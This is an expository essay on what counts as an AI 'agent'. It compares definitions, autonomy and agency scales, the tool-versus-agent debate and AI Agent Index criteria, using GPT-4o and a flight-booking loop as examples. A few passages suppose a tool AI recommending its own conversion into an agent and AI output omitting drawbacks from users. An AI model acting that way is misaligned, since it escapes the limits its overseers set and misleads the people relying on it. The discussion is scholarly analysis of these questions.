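Russell and colleagues list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Franklin and Graesser also accept the thermostat, because it continuously reads the temperature and acts in ways that change its later readings, though they remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes.

Their definition depends on feedback and persistence, not skill, so it counts a thermostat as an agent but excludes a single call to a model that can draft a legal letter. It would suit an engineer who wants to know what can go wrong unattended. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can heat an empty house all night, while one bad reply from bare GPT-4o has no effect until somebody uses it. The definition is far too broad for a regulator deciding which AI products to inspect.

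The weak notion excludes the thermostat, which does not communicate or take initiative. But Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, which has the same title as the earlier survey, counts the thermostat as an agent. Its definition requires only that an agent be situated in an environment and capable of autonomous action to meet its design objectives. The conditions of reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability now apply only to *intelligent* agents, and the thermostat is not one. The chapter also contrasts systems that must keep responding to a changing environment with "functional" systems, such as compilers, which take an input and return an output. Bare GPT-4o looks much more like a compiler in this respect.

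An ordinary thermostat isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, because it receives no reward and learns nothing. A thermostat that adjusted its schedule to raise a score for comfort and low bills would be one. It is less clear whether an ordinary thermostat is an agent in the sense of delegation. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe keeping the room at the right temperature as the thermostat's "delegated goal", and a householder does hand over that task. But the thermostat can't represent the householder to anyone. If it could order heating oil on the householder's account, the legal sense of "agent" would start to apply.

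The developers' definitions exclude the thermostat only because it contains no language model. That requirement is reasonable in documentation for people who build with language models, but too narrow elsewhere. Suppose an engineer replaced GPT-4o in the flight loop with an older kind of planning program that chose the same functions in the same order. Under these definitions the system would no longer be an agent, although it would still change the traveller's flight and spend their money.

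The definitions can't all be ranked from broad to narrow, because Weber's includes bare GPT-4o but not the thermostat, while Franklin and Graesser's includes the thermostat but not bare GPT-4o. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, respond to such minimal cases by treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. They allow that nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches have the most basic form of agency, though not enough for us to think of them as having much of it. They also observe that people don't usually call image classifiers agents, because these systems only predict and categorise.

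### Does the disagreement matter?

In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings gave two answers to the question of whether researchers need to agree on what "agent" means, and people still give both. One is that agreement hardly matters if many people are building useful applications. The other is that "agent" could become a "noise" term, used so loosely that it confuses the research community. Wooldridge later wrote that the term could end up like "user friendly".

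The relaxed reply, that people don't need to agree on one definition, has some merit. In *What is an Agent?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, participants proposed the textbook definition, the SDK's definition, acting on someone's behalf, and "LLM+Tools+Loop". One participant offered to settle it with a vote. Another pointed out that mathematics books often define the same word differently, and readers use the definition in the book they are reading. People who share a codebase can also manage without a single definition, because anyone unsure what "agent" means can look at what the program does.

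Bent argues that inconsistent use of the word "agent" is already causing harm. Two papers at one AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one linked several language models together to make medical decisions, while the other used reinforcement learning to train systems for tasks such as hide and seek. Benchmark designers each test their own idea of an agent, often without defining it, so their scores may not measure the same thing. Bent also fears that policymakers will adopt obsolete or incomplete definitions. The examples show that the word has many meanings. This plausibly makes research harder to reproduce, but the examples don't establish that, and the harm to policy is mostly a prediction.

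But the relaxed reply works only among people who can inspect the system. An airline that buys "an AI agent" might get a model with one line of instructions or a model running in a loop with access to payments, and either seller could cite OpenAI to justify the label. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a similar problem in governance, where applying the same standards to very different systems creates either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight.

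In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide, Willison says the immediate cause is that most people who say "agents" seem to assume everyone else shares their definition. If that is the problem, writers need to state a definition and stick to it, as Willison praises Anthropic for doing. The field then doesn't need to agree on one meaning, which is what Bent's proposed redefinition calls for.

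### Tests of a good definition

A definition of "agent" should fit its purpose, be possible to check against a system, and separate cases that need different treatment. How much each criterion matters depends on the decision.

Suppose an airline wants to know which software may change bookings without a clerk. Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't help, because it classifies bare GPT-4o, the loop and the pocket calculator the same way. Anthropic's definition is more useful because it separates the loop from the chatbot. But it excludes the hard-coded booking workflow along with the chatbot, even though that workflow can charge the traveller $60, just as the loop can. To control payments, the airline would do better to ask whether a system can complete a payment without approval, and it may not need the word "agent".

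Anthropic's definition is the right one when the same airline plans its testing, because engineers can test a fixed sequence branch by branch, whereas the loop may call functions in an order that nobody has tested.

Whether anyone can check a definition depends largely on its wording. An engineer can read the code to see whether the model's output determines the next step, and the logs to see whether results return as input. Terms like "independently" and "its own agenda" are much harder to apply until someone ties them to an observation, such as the loop finishing the change with no human approving any step. The permissions that the traveller granted show the system's authority. Usually only the developer can confirm whether training used reward.

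A definition that is easy to check may barely distinguish one system from another. For example, anyone can see whether a system takes a prompt and returns a response, but nearly every product built on GPT-4o does that. Requiring pro-activeness would distinguish sharply between those products if people could agree on what counts as taking the initiative.

Any definition of "agent" will have borderline cases. Franklin and Graesser expected theirs to fail on such cases, arguing that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. An airline can use a definition that classifies thermostats oddly, because it will never have to classify one. ChatGPT with GPT-4o is a borderline case under both Anthropic's definition and Franklin and Graesser's, which is a more serious problem for anyone writing rules for chat products. Those rules would have to specify whether choosing a web search counts as directing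 a process, and whether a user's next message counts as feedback from the environment.

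## Grading a system from tool to assistant to agent

ChatGPT with GPT-4o is hard to classify as either "agent" or "not an agent" because it chooses some of its own steps and leaves the rest to the user. Many researchers prefer to ask how agentic a system is. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes agency as a "branching spectrum" on which a saw, a chess program, a language model and a human have different amounts and types of agency. If the spectrum branches, a single number can't describe a system's agency, and anyone grading it has to choose what to measure.

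Researchers haven't agreed on that choice either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, uses five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intent over time. Other scales use one, four, or eight.

### Four characteristics that increase agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

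- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead

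Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic to look through the papers and compile the document. WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that browsed the web, could do this to some extent. The person no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to specify them.

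Underspecification rises most in this example, because the user gives a topic instead of a long series of instructions. Directness of impact hardly changes, since the result is still a document for somebody to read. In the flight example, directness of impact rises most, because only the agent loop changes the booking without a person in between. Underspecification hardly changes, since the traveller types the same vague request to ChatGPT and to the loop.

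Chan and colleagues use factory robots to separate agency from autonomy. Many of these robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues conclude that they are autonomous but don't have agency. On a scale of degrees, "very little agency" would be more accurate, because a robot that welds a car door affects the world without a human in between. It scores low mainly on underspecification, assuming that engineers programmed each movement in advance.

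Chan and colleagues wrote the paper to anticipate harm. They want to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people.

### Four dimensions with levels

The four characteristics have no defined levels, so two people could agree that a system has "some" directness of impact and mean quite different amounts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define levels from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Three of these scales are simple lists.

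| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, with no transfer even to similar ones |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
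| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the exceptions | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works across most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Does every human cognitive task |

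Efficacy is a system's ability to perceive its environment and change it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by combining how much impact the system has with how consequential its environment is. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it affects material objects directly.

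| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the observation-only column, the matrix follows a simple rule. If i is the impact (1 for minor, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and e is the environment (1 for simulated, 2 for mediated, 3 for physical), then:

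E = i + e − 1

So a robot that can nudge one object in a warehouse gets the same level, E.3, as a program with complete control over a simulated city. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as rough estimates to make before deployment and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

A more serious gap is that the matrix has no row for software that acts directly on other software with real consequences, as the flight loop does. When the scaffold changes a booking, no person acts on the output, so the environment is not mediated, but the system doesn't handle a physical object either.

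Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used the scales to profile four systems.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses and makes its moves without supervision, although people start and end the games. It can affect only the outcome of a game, its single goal is to win, and it does nothing but play Go. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat-only version of ChatGPT, produces answers by itself but depends on people to start tasks and check the results. It can influence what people think and decide, but its replies have no other effect until somebody acts on them.

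Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a model with access to tools such as browser control. It scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy because it executes long sequences of actions without direct supervision, and higher on goal complexity because it coordinates several objectives. Waymo's driverless car scores highest on efficacy because it moves through physical traffic, where it can't undo its actions. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but it only drives, so it scores G.2 on generality.

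### GPT-4o on the same scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not score GPT-4o, so the scores below are new. They apply to the version of the flight loop that asks the traveller before paying the $60.

| Dimension | Bare GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | GPT-4o in the flight loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.1: writes one reply, and the caller does the rest | A.2: answers, searches and drafts, but the user starts and checks each turn | A.3: does most steps, but asks before paying |
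| Efficacy | E.2: can influence a reader, who has to act on the text | E.2: the same, because its searches change nothing | E.3: makes lasting changes to a booking |
| Goal complexity | GC.3: splits a complicated request into parts and deals with each in its reply | GC.3: does the same over several turns | GC.3: finds the booking, searches for flights and makes the change |
| Generality | G.3: translates, writes code and gives advice | G.3: covers the same range | G.2: acts only on flight bookings |

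Some of these scores are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 got A.2 for generating responses and solving problems within a conversation. Bare GPT-4o does nearly the same, but it gets A.1 here because it can't continue a conversation unless the caller resends the earlier messages. One could also argue for giving the loop GC.4, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools got that score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system completes, measured in human effort. METR's estimate of about nine minutes for GPT-4o supports the lower score.

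The loop is less general than the chat product because its scaffold offers only three functions, all for flights. With the general-purpose tools in METR's scaffold, the same model would get G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile can change when developers add tools, memory or reasoning, even if the base model stays the same. Here, connecting GPT-4o to an airline raised its efficacy and lowered its generality.

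### Why a total score misleads

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rightly don't add up a system's levels across dimensions. Their numbers would give ChatGPT-3.5 ten points and AlphaGo seven, although AlphaGo has more autonomy. In the GPT-4o table, the flight loop would get eleven and the chat product ten, but those totals wouldn't show that only the loop can spend the traveller's money. The levels are also only ranks, so the step from A.1 to A.2 may not be as big as the step from G.2 to G.3.

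Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, provide a clearer example of dimensions that disagree. They built a typology with eight dimensions, each scored from 0 (non-agentic) to 3 (a speculative level comparable to general intelligence). Four of them describe what they call cognitive agency: knowledge scope, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms. The other four describe environmental agency: perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context. Wissuchek and Zschech tested the typology against 43 systems with the help of OpenAI's Deep Research, then scored four more products from technical documents and their own trials. Adding up their scores gives:

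| Product | Cognitive agency (of 12) | Environmental agency (of 12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Microsoft Copilot Agents | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| OpenAI Operator | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The total scores of Deep Research and Copilot Agents differ by only one point, though the systems have little in common. Deep Research revises its own reasoning over many steps but then only writes a report. Copilot Agents run continuously and use tools to act in other software, but Wissuchek and Zschech gave them zero for reasoning. A company worried about unsupervised changes to its records would want to examine Copilot Agents first, but the total scores give it almost no reason to do so.

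Wissuchek and Zschech do keep the two halves apart when they sort products into types. They also rate AI based on large models as arguably the most agentic so far. They judge that it meets four conditions (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and having goals) more fully than reinforcement learning or supervised learning, in which a model learns to sort inputs into fixed categories. Large models respond to context, produce output without step-by-step guidance, improve through feedback and further training, and can break a high-level objective such as managing a meeting into smaller tasks.

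This rating covers a whole family of systems and relies on things that happen outside a single call. By the typology's definitions, bare GPT-4o would score zero on five of the eight dimensions: reasoning, interactivity, operation, use of context and self-improvement. It would score well only on perception, because it takes images as well as text. Anyone who cites the typology to show that GPT-4o is highly agentic must therefore mean GPT-4o with tools and repeated calls.

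### Five levels defined by the user's role

Measuring only one property also avoids the problem of totals. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade only autonomy, which they define as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Giving it many more tools would increase its agency, and making it keep asking for feedback would reduce its autonomy.

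Each level corresponds to a role for the user. To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. In each case, the user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions, but does nothing until the user asks or approves.
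2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide the tasks. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore and whether the references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
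4. **Approver.** The agent chooses the sources, the data and the format. It contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs confirmation for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give any input.

ChatGPT with GPT-4o fits level 1, since it waits for a prompt and leaves the long-term plan to the user. The flight loop can fit several levels, even if its model and functions stay the same. If it shows the traveller the three Friday departures and asks which they prefer, the traveller is a consultant. If it picks the 9:40 and asks only about the $60, the traveller is an approver. If it pays without asking and the traveller can only switch it off, the traveller is an observer.

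Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at level 2, presumably because users could take over its browser. Wissuchek and Zschech gave the same product the highest scores of the four they tested. These results are compatible because the first scale measures how much the user takes part, while the second mostly measures what the product can do.

Autonomy and skill are harder to separate in a test. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. This works for an agent that stops to ask for approval, because it fails when nobody answers. But an agent that never asks for help and often fails would be hard to place. GPT-4o in METR's scaffold worked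 without a user and completed few hour-long tasks, so it would miss level 5 for lack of skill, although its design left no role for a user. The result also depends on how difficult the tasks are.

Other scales use similar words for different levels, as Lassiter and Bent's comparison of several scales shows. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, AI can be a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent, and "agent" means fully autonomous AI. The flight loop wouldn't qualify as an agent if it asked before paying, and neither would most products now sold as agents. ChatGPT with GPT-4o would be a "consultant", because it does substantial work but only when a person asks. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for one of the user's roles.

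### Working criteria for tool, assistant and agent

Four questions based on the levels distinguish tools, assistants and agents reasonably well: who starts the work, who chooses the steps, who carries them out, and who can stop them.

| Question | Tool | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | A person, for each use | A person, for each request | A person, a schedule or an event, once for the whole task |
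| Who chooses the steps? | The person | The system within a request, the person between requests | The system |
| Who executes them? | The person acts on the output | The system prepares, and the person makes any outside change | The system |
| Who can stop them? | The person, by not acting on the output | The person, by not making another request | Only someone with a working way to interrupt |

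By these criteria, a system is an agent if, before returning control, it chooses steps and carries them out with effects outside the conversation. GPT-4o on its own is then a tool, ChatGPT with GPT-4o is an assistant, and GPT-4o in the flight loop is an agent.

A system's grade depends mostly on whether it chooses and executes the steps itself. Who starts the task matters less, because a system that waits for a request can still do everything afterwards by itself. Whether people can stop the system doesn't determine its grade, but it affects how dangerous a mistake is. A traveller can ignore bad advice from bare GPT-4o, but to keep the loop from booking the wrong flight, somebody has to notice in time and have a way to interrupt it.

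Some systems are hard to grade because the answers suggest different grades. A hard-coded booking program and a factory robot both execute every step without choosing any. Neither is an assistant or an agent by these criteria. "Tool" also fits poorly because nobody operates them step by step, so "automation" is the better word.

Deep Research is an assistant because its searches change nothing outside the system and it ends by giving the user a report. It looks like an agent because it chooses and runs its own searches for many minutes, and it is far more independent than ChatGPT with GPT-4o. If it could also email the report to a client, it would be an agent.

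Researchers disagree about how to classify GitHub Copilot, a product that helps programmers write code. Wissuchek and Zschech use it as an example of an agentic system because it observes the programmer's work and generates code in response to changes. Feng and colleagues describe code completion as something a level 1 agent does, with the user in charge. By the four questions, a version of Copilot that only suggests code is an assistant, because it makes suggestions without a request but the programmer decides whether the code goes into the file.

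A flight loop that asks for approval before every tool call is perhaps the hardest case to place between assistant and agent. The model chooses each step, and the scaffold executes it only after the traveller agrees. The loop is closer to an assistant if the traveller considers each proposal, because control returns to a person every time, but it is an agent in practice if the traveller clicks "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues worry about such rubber-stamping at level 4. The code is the same either way, so an inspector would have to watch people use the system to grade it.

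### The argument over "tool AI"

Long before GPT-4o existed, people were arguing about whether advanced AI could remain a tool. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI and is now called MIRI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

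Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores each one and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no reason to trick the driver, since it isn't trying to get anyone to take a particular road. Karnofsky described the difference as two short programs with the same first instruction:

- Tool: calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the data. Then summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely effects and the alternatives.
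- Agent: calculate which action would maximise P, given the data. Then execute that action.

Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what the system does with the result, so they can choose the safer second instruction. Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could take this form. He argued that a tool AGI would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, and he considered it the natural default picture of how AGI would work.

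In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes this argument at length and replies that people won't leave such systems as tools, partly for economic reasons. Users want to be at their destination more than they want good directions, and a person who has to carry out every action slows the system down. If the person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can't make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. Suppose the flight change takes five minutes, 30 seconds for ChatGPT and the rest for the traveller on the airline's website. Then h is 0.9, and even an infinitely fast model would speed up the process by only about 11%, so most of the possible gain comes from letting the software make the change.

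Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves it suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because of their opponents' human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because the ability to act helps a system learn. A system that can choose its own training examples, run experiments or look things up can learn more from the same amount of data. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action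 except to answer.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares the best possible systems, which developers may not know how to build. Gwern acknowledges that agents can be harder to implement and need much more computing power to train. GPT-4o is a partial counterexample to the broader argument, because it learned largely by continuing existing text and is still useful for a very wide range of work.

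Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, gives a different reason for concern. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. The best plan may well be to let the AI pursue the goal itself, in which case the tool would recommend its own conversion into an agent without having taken any action.

Google Maps is also less clearly a tool than it looks. Gwern points out that Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and that drivers who follow the directions alter the traffic data Google receives. On this view, the service as a whole has become an agent with a hidden objective. By the four questions, the app is still a tool on any single trip, because the driver starts it and does the driving. Gwern and Karnofsky disagree because Gwern is classifying a company's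 service over years, while Karnofsky was classifying software that displays a route.

### What has happened since

Eleven years after Karnofsky's post, readers of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* discussed who had been right. One gave Karnofsky credit for foreseeing something like the generative AI boom, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, one reader objected that language models had surprisingly little agency for how intelligent they seemed, and that nobody had predicted the gap. Another replied that in June 2020, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's API, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run autonomously.

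Both comments are right about different things. A language model called once stops after its reply, and so did GPT-4o. But people quickly added the parts a model needs to act, because a system that acts is worth more to them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the same explanation, that AI companies are making their systems agentic because users want it. OpenAI went from offering GPT-4o in a chat window to releasing Operator and then ChatGPT agent.

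Karnofsky was right that the calculation and the action are separable. GPT-4o can write "take the 9:40" for a traveller to read, or output a tool call that changes the booking to the 9:40, and the developer decides which of the two has any effect. This also made Gwern's prediction easy to fulfil, because a developer who can turn an agent into a tool by changing only the last step can do the reverse just as easily, as the flight loop shows.

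Bare GPT-4o also lacks part of what was supposed to make tools safe. Karnofsky imagined software that shows users its options, their scores and their likely effects. GPT-4o usually gives one fluent answer, and any explanation it offers is also generated text, which may omit a drawback that would have changed the user's mind. Gwern warned about such omissions and about people checking a system's output less as they come to trust it.

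### Using degrees to make decisions

A graded scale can still support yes-or-no decisions, just as a doctor measures temperature in degrees and then decides whether to treat a fever. It is fair to object that a rating like "A.3, E.3, GC.3, G.2" doesn't by itself settle whether an airline should allow a system into its booking software, but the same objection applies to any scale.

Organisations can set different rules for different levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. The airline could, for example, let level 1 systems answer questions freely, require a spending limit for level 4 systems and ban level 5 systems.

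Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for the same purpose. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests, then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. If the developer of the flight loop added a function for issuing refunds, the loop would have to go through certification again, even though GPT-4o hadn't changed.

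The scale doesn't determine where to draw the line, and a line in the wrong place can separate systems that are almost equally risky. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. They point out that the risks are similar if approval takes one click. The airline would have the same problem if it banned loops that pay automatically and allowed loops that pay only after the traveller approves, unless it also checked whether travellers read the request.

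## Applying a pass-or-fail test to GPT-4o

Anyone who compiles a list of AI agents has to include or exclude each candidate, even if a scale could grade it more finely. Researchers at MIT and several other universities have compiled the AI Agent Index twice, and they treated ChatGPT differently each time. The 2024 edition used ChatGPT with GPT-4o as the threshold that other systems had to exceed to be listed. The 2025 edition lists ChatGPT as an agent.

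### The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index

Casper and colleagues compiled the 2024 edition as a snapshot of the systems available on December 31 of that year. They built a decision graph around the four characteristics that make a system more agentic according to Chan and colleagues, such as directness of impact, but didn't adopt a definition of "agent". Sixty-seven systems passed, and 50 of those specialised in software engineering or operating computers.

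The graph left out language models themselves. Casper and colleagues give Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct as an example, and the same rule excludes GPT-4o on its own, though a product built on GPT-4o could still qualify.

Such a product also needed a meaningfully higher degree of agency than "ChatGPT-4o", the paper's name for the chat product. According to a footnote, users of ChatGPT-4o could customise its system prompt, have open-ended conversations with it, and get it to search the web and synthesise the results. Taskade, Vonage AI Virtual Assistant, Talkdesk, IBM WatsonX and ActionAgents did not meet this requirement.

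In the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues used ChatGPT with GPT-4o as the bar that other systems had to exceed, and never tested the product itself. It could not have passed, because nothing can have more agency than itself, so the edition is not a finding that ChatGPT with GPT-4o is not an agent. Whoever is judging must also decide how much more agency counts as "meaningfully" more.

Absence from the list is weak evidence about other systems too, because several of the rules had little to do with agency. Casper and colleagues left out unnamed systems, which are often simple baselines that researchers build for a benchmark, such as GPT-4o in METR's basic scaffold. They also left out systems that can't do a diverse range of tasks, a rule that would exclude the flight loop. OpenAI's Operator missed the cut-off date by 23 days. The last step of the graph also let them add systems at their own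 discretion, and they used it only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3, which is itself a model.

### The 2025 edition

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, screened 95 candidates and admitted 30. They didn't propose a definition either, but they replaced the comparison with ChatGPT by four agency criteria, and a system had to meet all of them:

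- autonomy: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user
- goal complexity: it takes a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own
- environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools
- generality: it handles underspecified instructions and adapts to new, related tasks

To pass on autonomy, a system must reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. Staufer and colleagues equate this with level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where the system does most tasks by itself. The two levels are not obviously the same, so a system that does half the work could pass under the first description but fail under the second.

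Candidates also had to show some sign of impact, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, each had to be a public, general-purpose product that people can use without programming.

ChatGPT was included because of its most agentic mode, ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI added in July 2025. Staufer and colleagues put this mode at levels 2 to 4, while ordinary chat in the same product is still at level 1, too low to meet the autonomy criterion. They warn that users may not anticipate when a request will trigger a consequential action.

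Both the product and the criteria changed between the editions, but applying each edition's criteria to the other year's product separates the effects. The late-2024 version of ChatGPT would fail the 2025 criteria, because it could search the web but had no write access. The late-2025 version would pass the 2024 test, because a product that fills in forms and places orders has meaningfully more agency than one that only searches. So the change in the product explains ChatGPT's new status, and the change in the criteria made no difference.

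The new criteria did matter for other systems. Staufer and colleagues left out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but included Anthropic's Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code. The AI Agent Index also covers fewer systems in greater depth than before. IBM watsonx, which did not qualify in 2024, is on the 2025 list, though the name may now refer to different software.

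Fixed criteria stay the same when products change, which is a clear advantage over a comparison. If the bar had been "more agency than ChatGPT", with no version given in the text or a footnote, it would have risen each time OpenAI updated the product.

### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent wants a minimum that every agent has to meet before anyone grades it. There are three requirements:

- environmental impact: the system takes actions that meaningfully and persistently alter its environment, in ways that others can observe or measure
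- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues a defined objective through planning and several steps, and adapts to its environment
- state awareness: it keeps and updates a representation of its environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions

For each requirement, Bent names a type of system that fails it. Basic chatbots have no lasting impact, models that respond only to the immediate context have no real goal, and models that process every input independently have no state. GPT-4o on its own fits all three descriptions.

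Language models with tools are an edge case for Bent. They may qualify if their tool use has a genuine impact, they maintain a clear state, and their behaviour is goal-directed "beyond simple pattern matching". That last phrase is hard to apply. Someone who thinks that language models only ever match patterns will fail every agent loop, and Bent doesn't specify an observation that would prove them wrong. The more concrete parts of the requirement are easier to check. When the 9:40 sold out, the flight loop kept the same objective and changed its next step. (Whether the model itself has goals is a separate question, which needs its own tests.)

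Bent applies the requirements somewhat inconsistently. A standard robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent, although Bent says it can't improve through experience. Static expert systems, which give advice based on stored rules, don't count, partly because they can't learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements. A better reason for excluding these systems would be that they only advise people and change nothing themselves.

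### Goal, perception and action

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, who also wrote *Agentic AI in Law and Finance* (2026), classify systems by six yes-or-no properties. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* includes their classification model as a checklist.

| Tier | Property | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agency | Goal | Pursue a defined objective |
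| Minimal agency | Perception | Receive information from its environment |
| Minimal agency | Action | Be able to affect its environment |
| Agentic system | Iteration | Repeat a cycle of perceiving and acting |
| Agentic system | Adaptation | Change its behaviour in response to feedback |
| Agentic system | Termination | Have a defined stopping condition |

A system that lacks goal, perception or action is "non-agentic". One that has all six properties is an "agentic system".

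The lower tier is easy to reach. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses almost the same conditions, defining an agent as a distinguished entity within a larger system that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. The paper calls this "still a very weak definition" and counts bacteria as agents.

GPT-4o on its own has a goal only in the limited sense that a request gives it an objective, and it perceives the request. It does not act, unless producing text counts as action. The flight loop has all six properties, but whether it counts as adaptive depends on ARC's wording. ARC's text refers to feedback from the user, while its table refers only to feedback. An airline's rejection is not user feedback, so a loop that never consults the traveller would pass only under the table's wording.

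ARC also changes the test for some products. A company may not be able to tick the action box for a "knowledge assistant", which retrieves and summarises information. In that case, goal and perception are enough for minimal agency. An airline that used bare GPT-4o to answer questions about baggage could therefore record the model as having minimal agency. ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which adjusts to a user's corrections, could even be classified as an agentic system.

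This exception does little harm inside ARC, where the result doesn't affect a product's risk tier. But it removes the property that separates a model that answers questions from a system that changes bookings, so a pass under the exception isn't evidence that GPT-4o is an agent.

### Dias Ferreira's five elements

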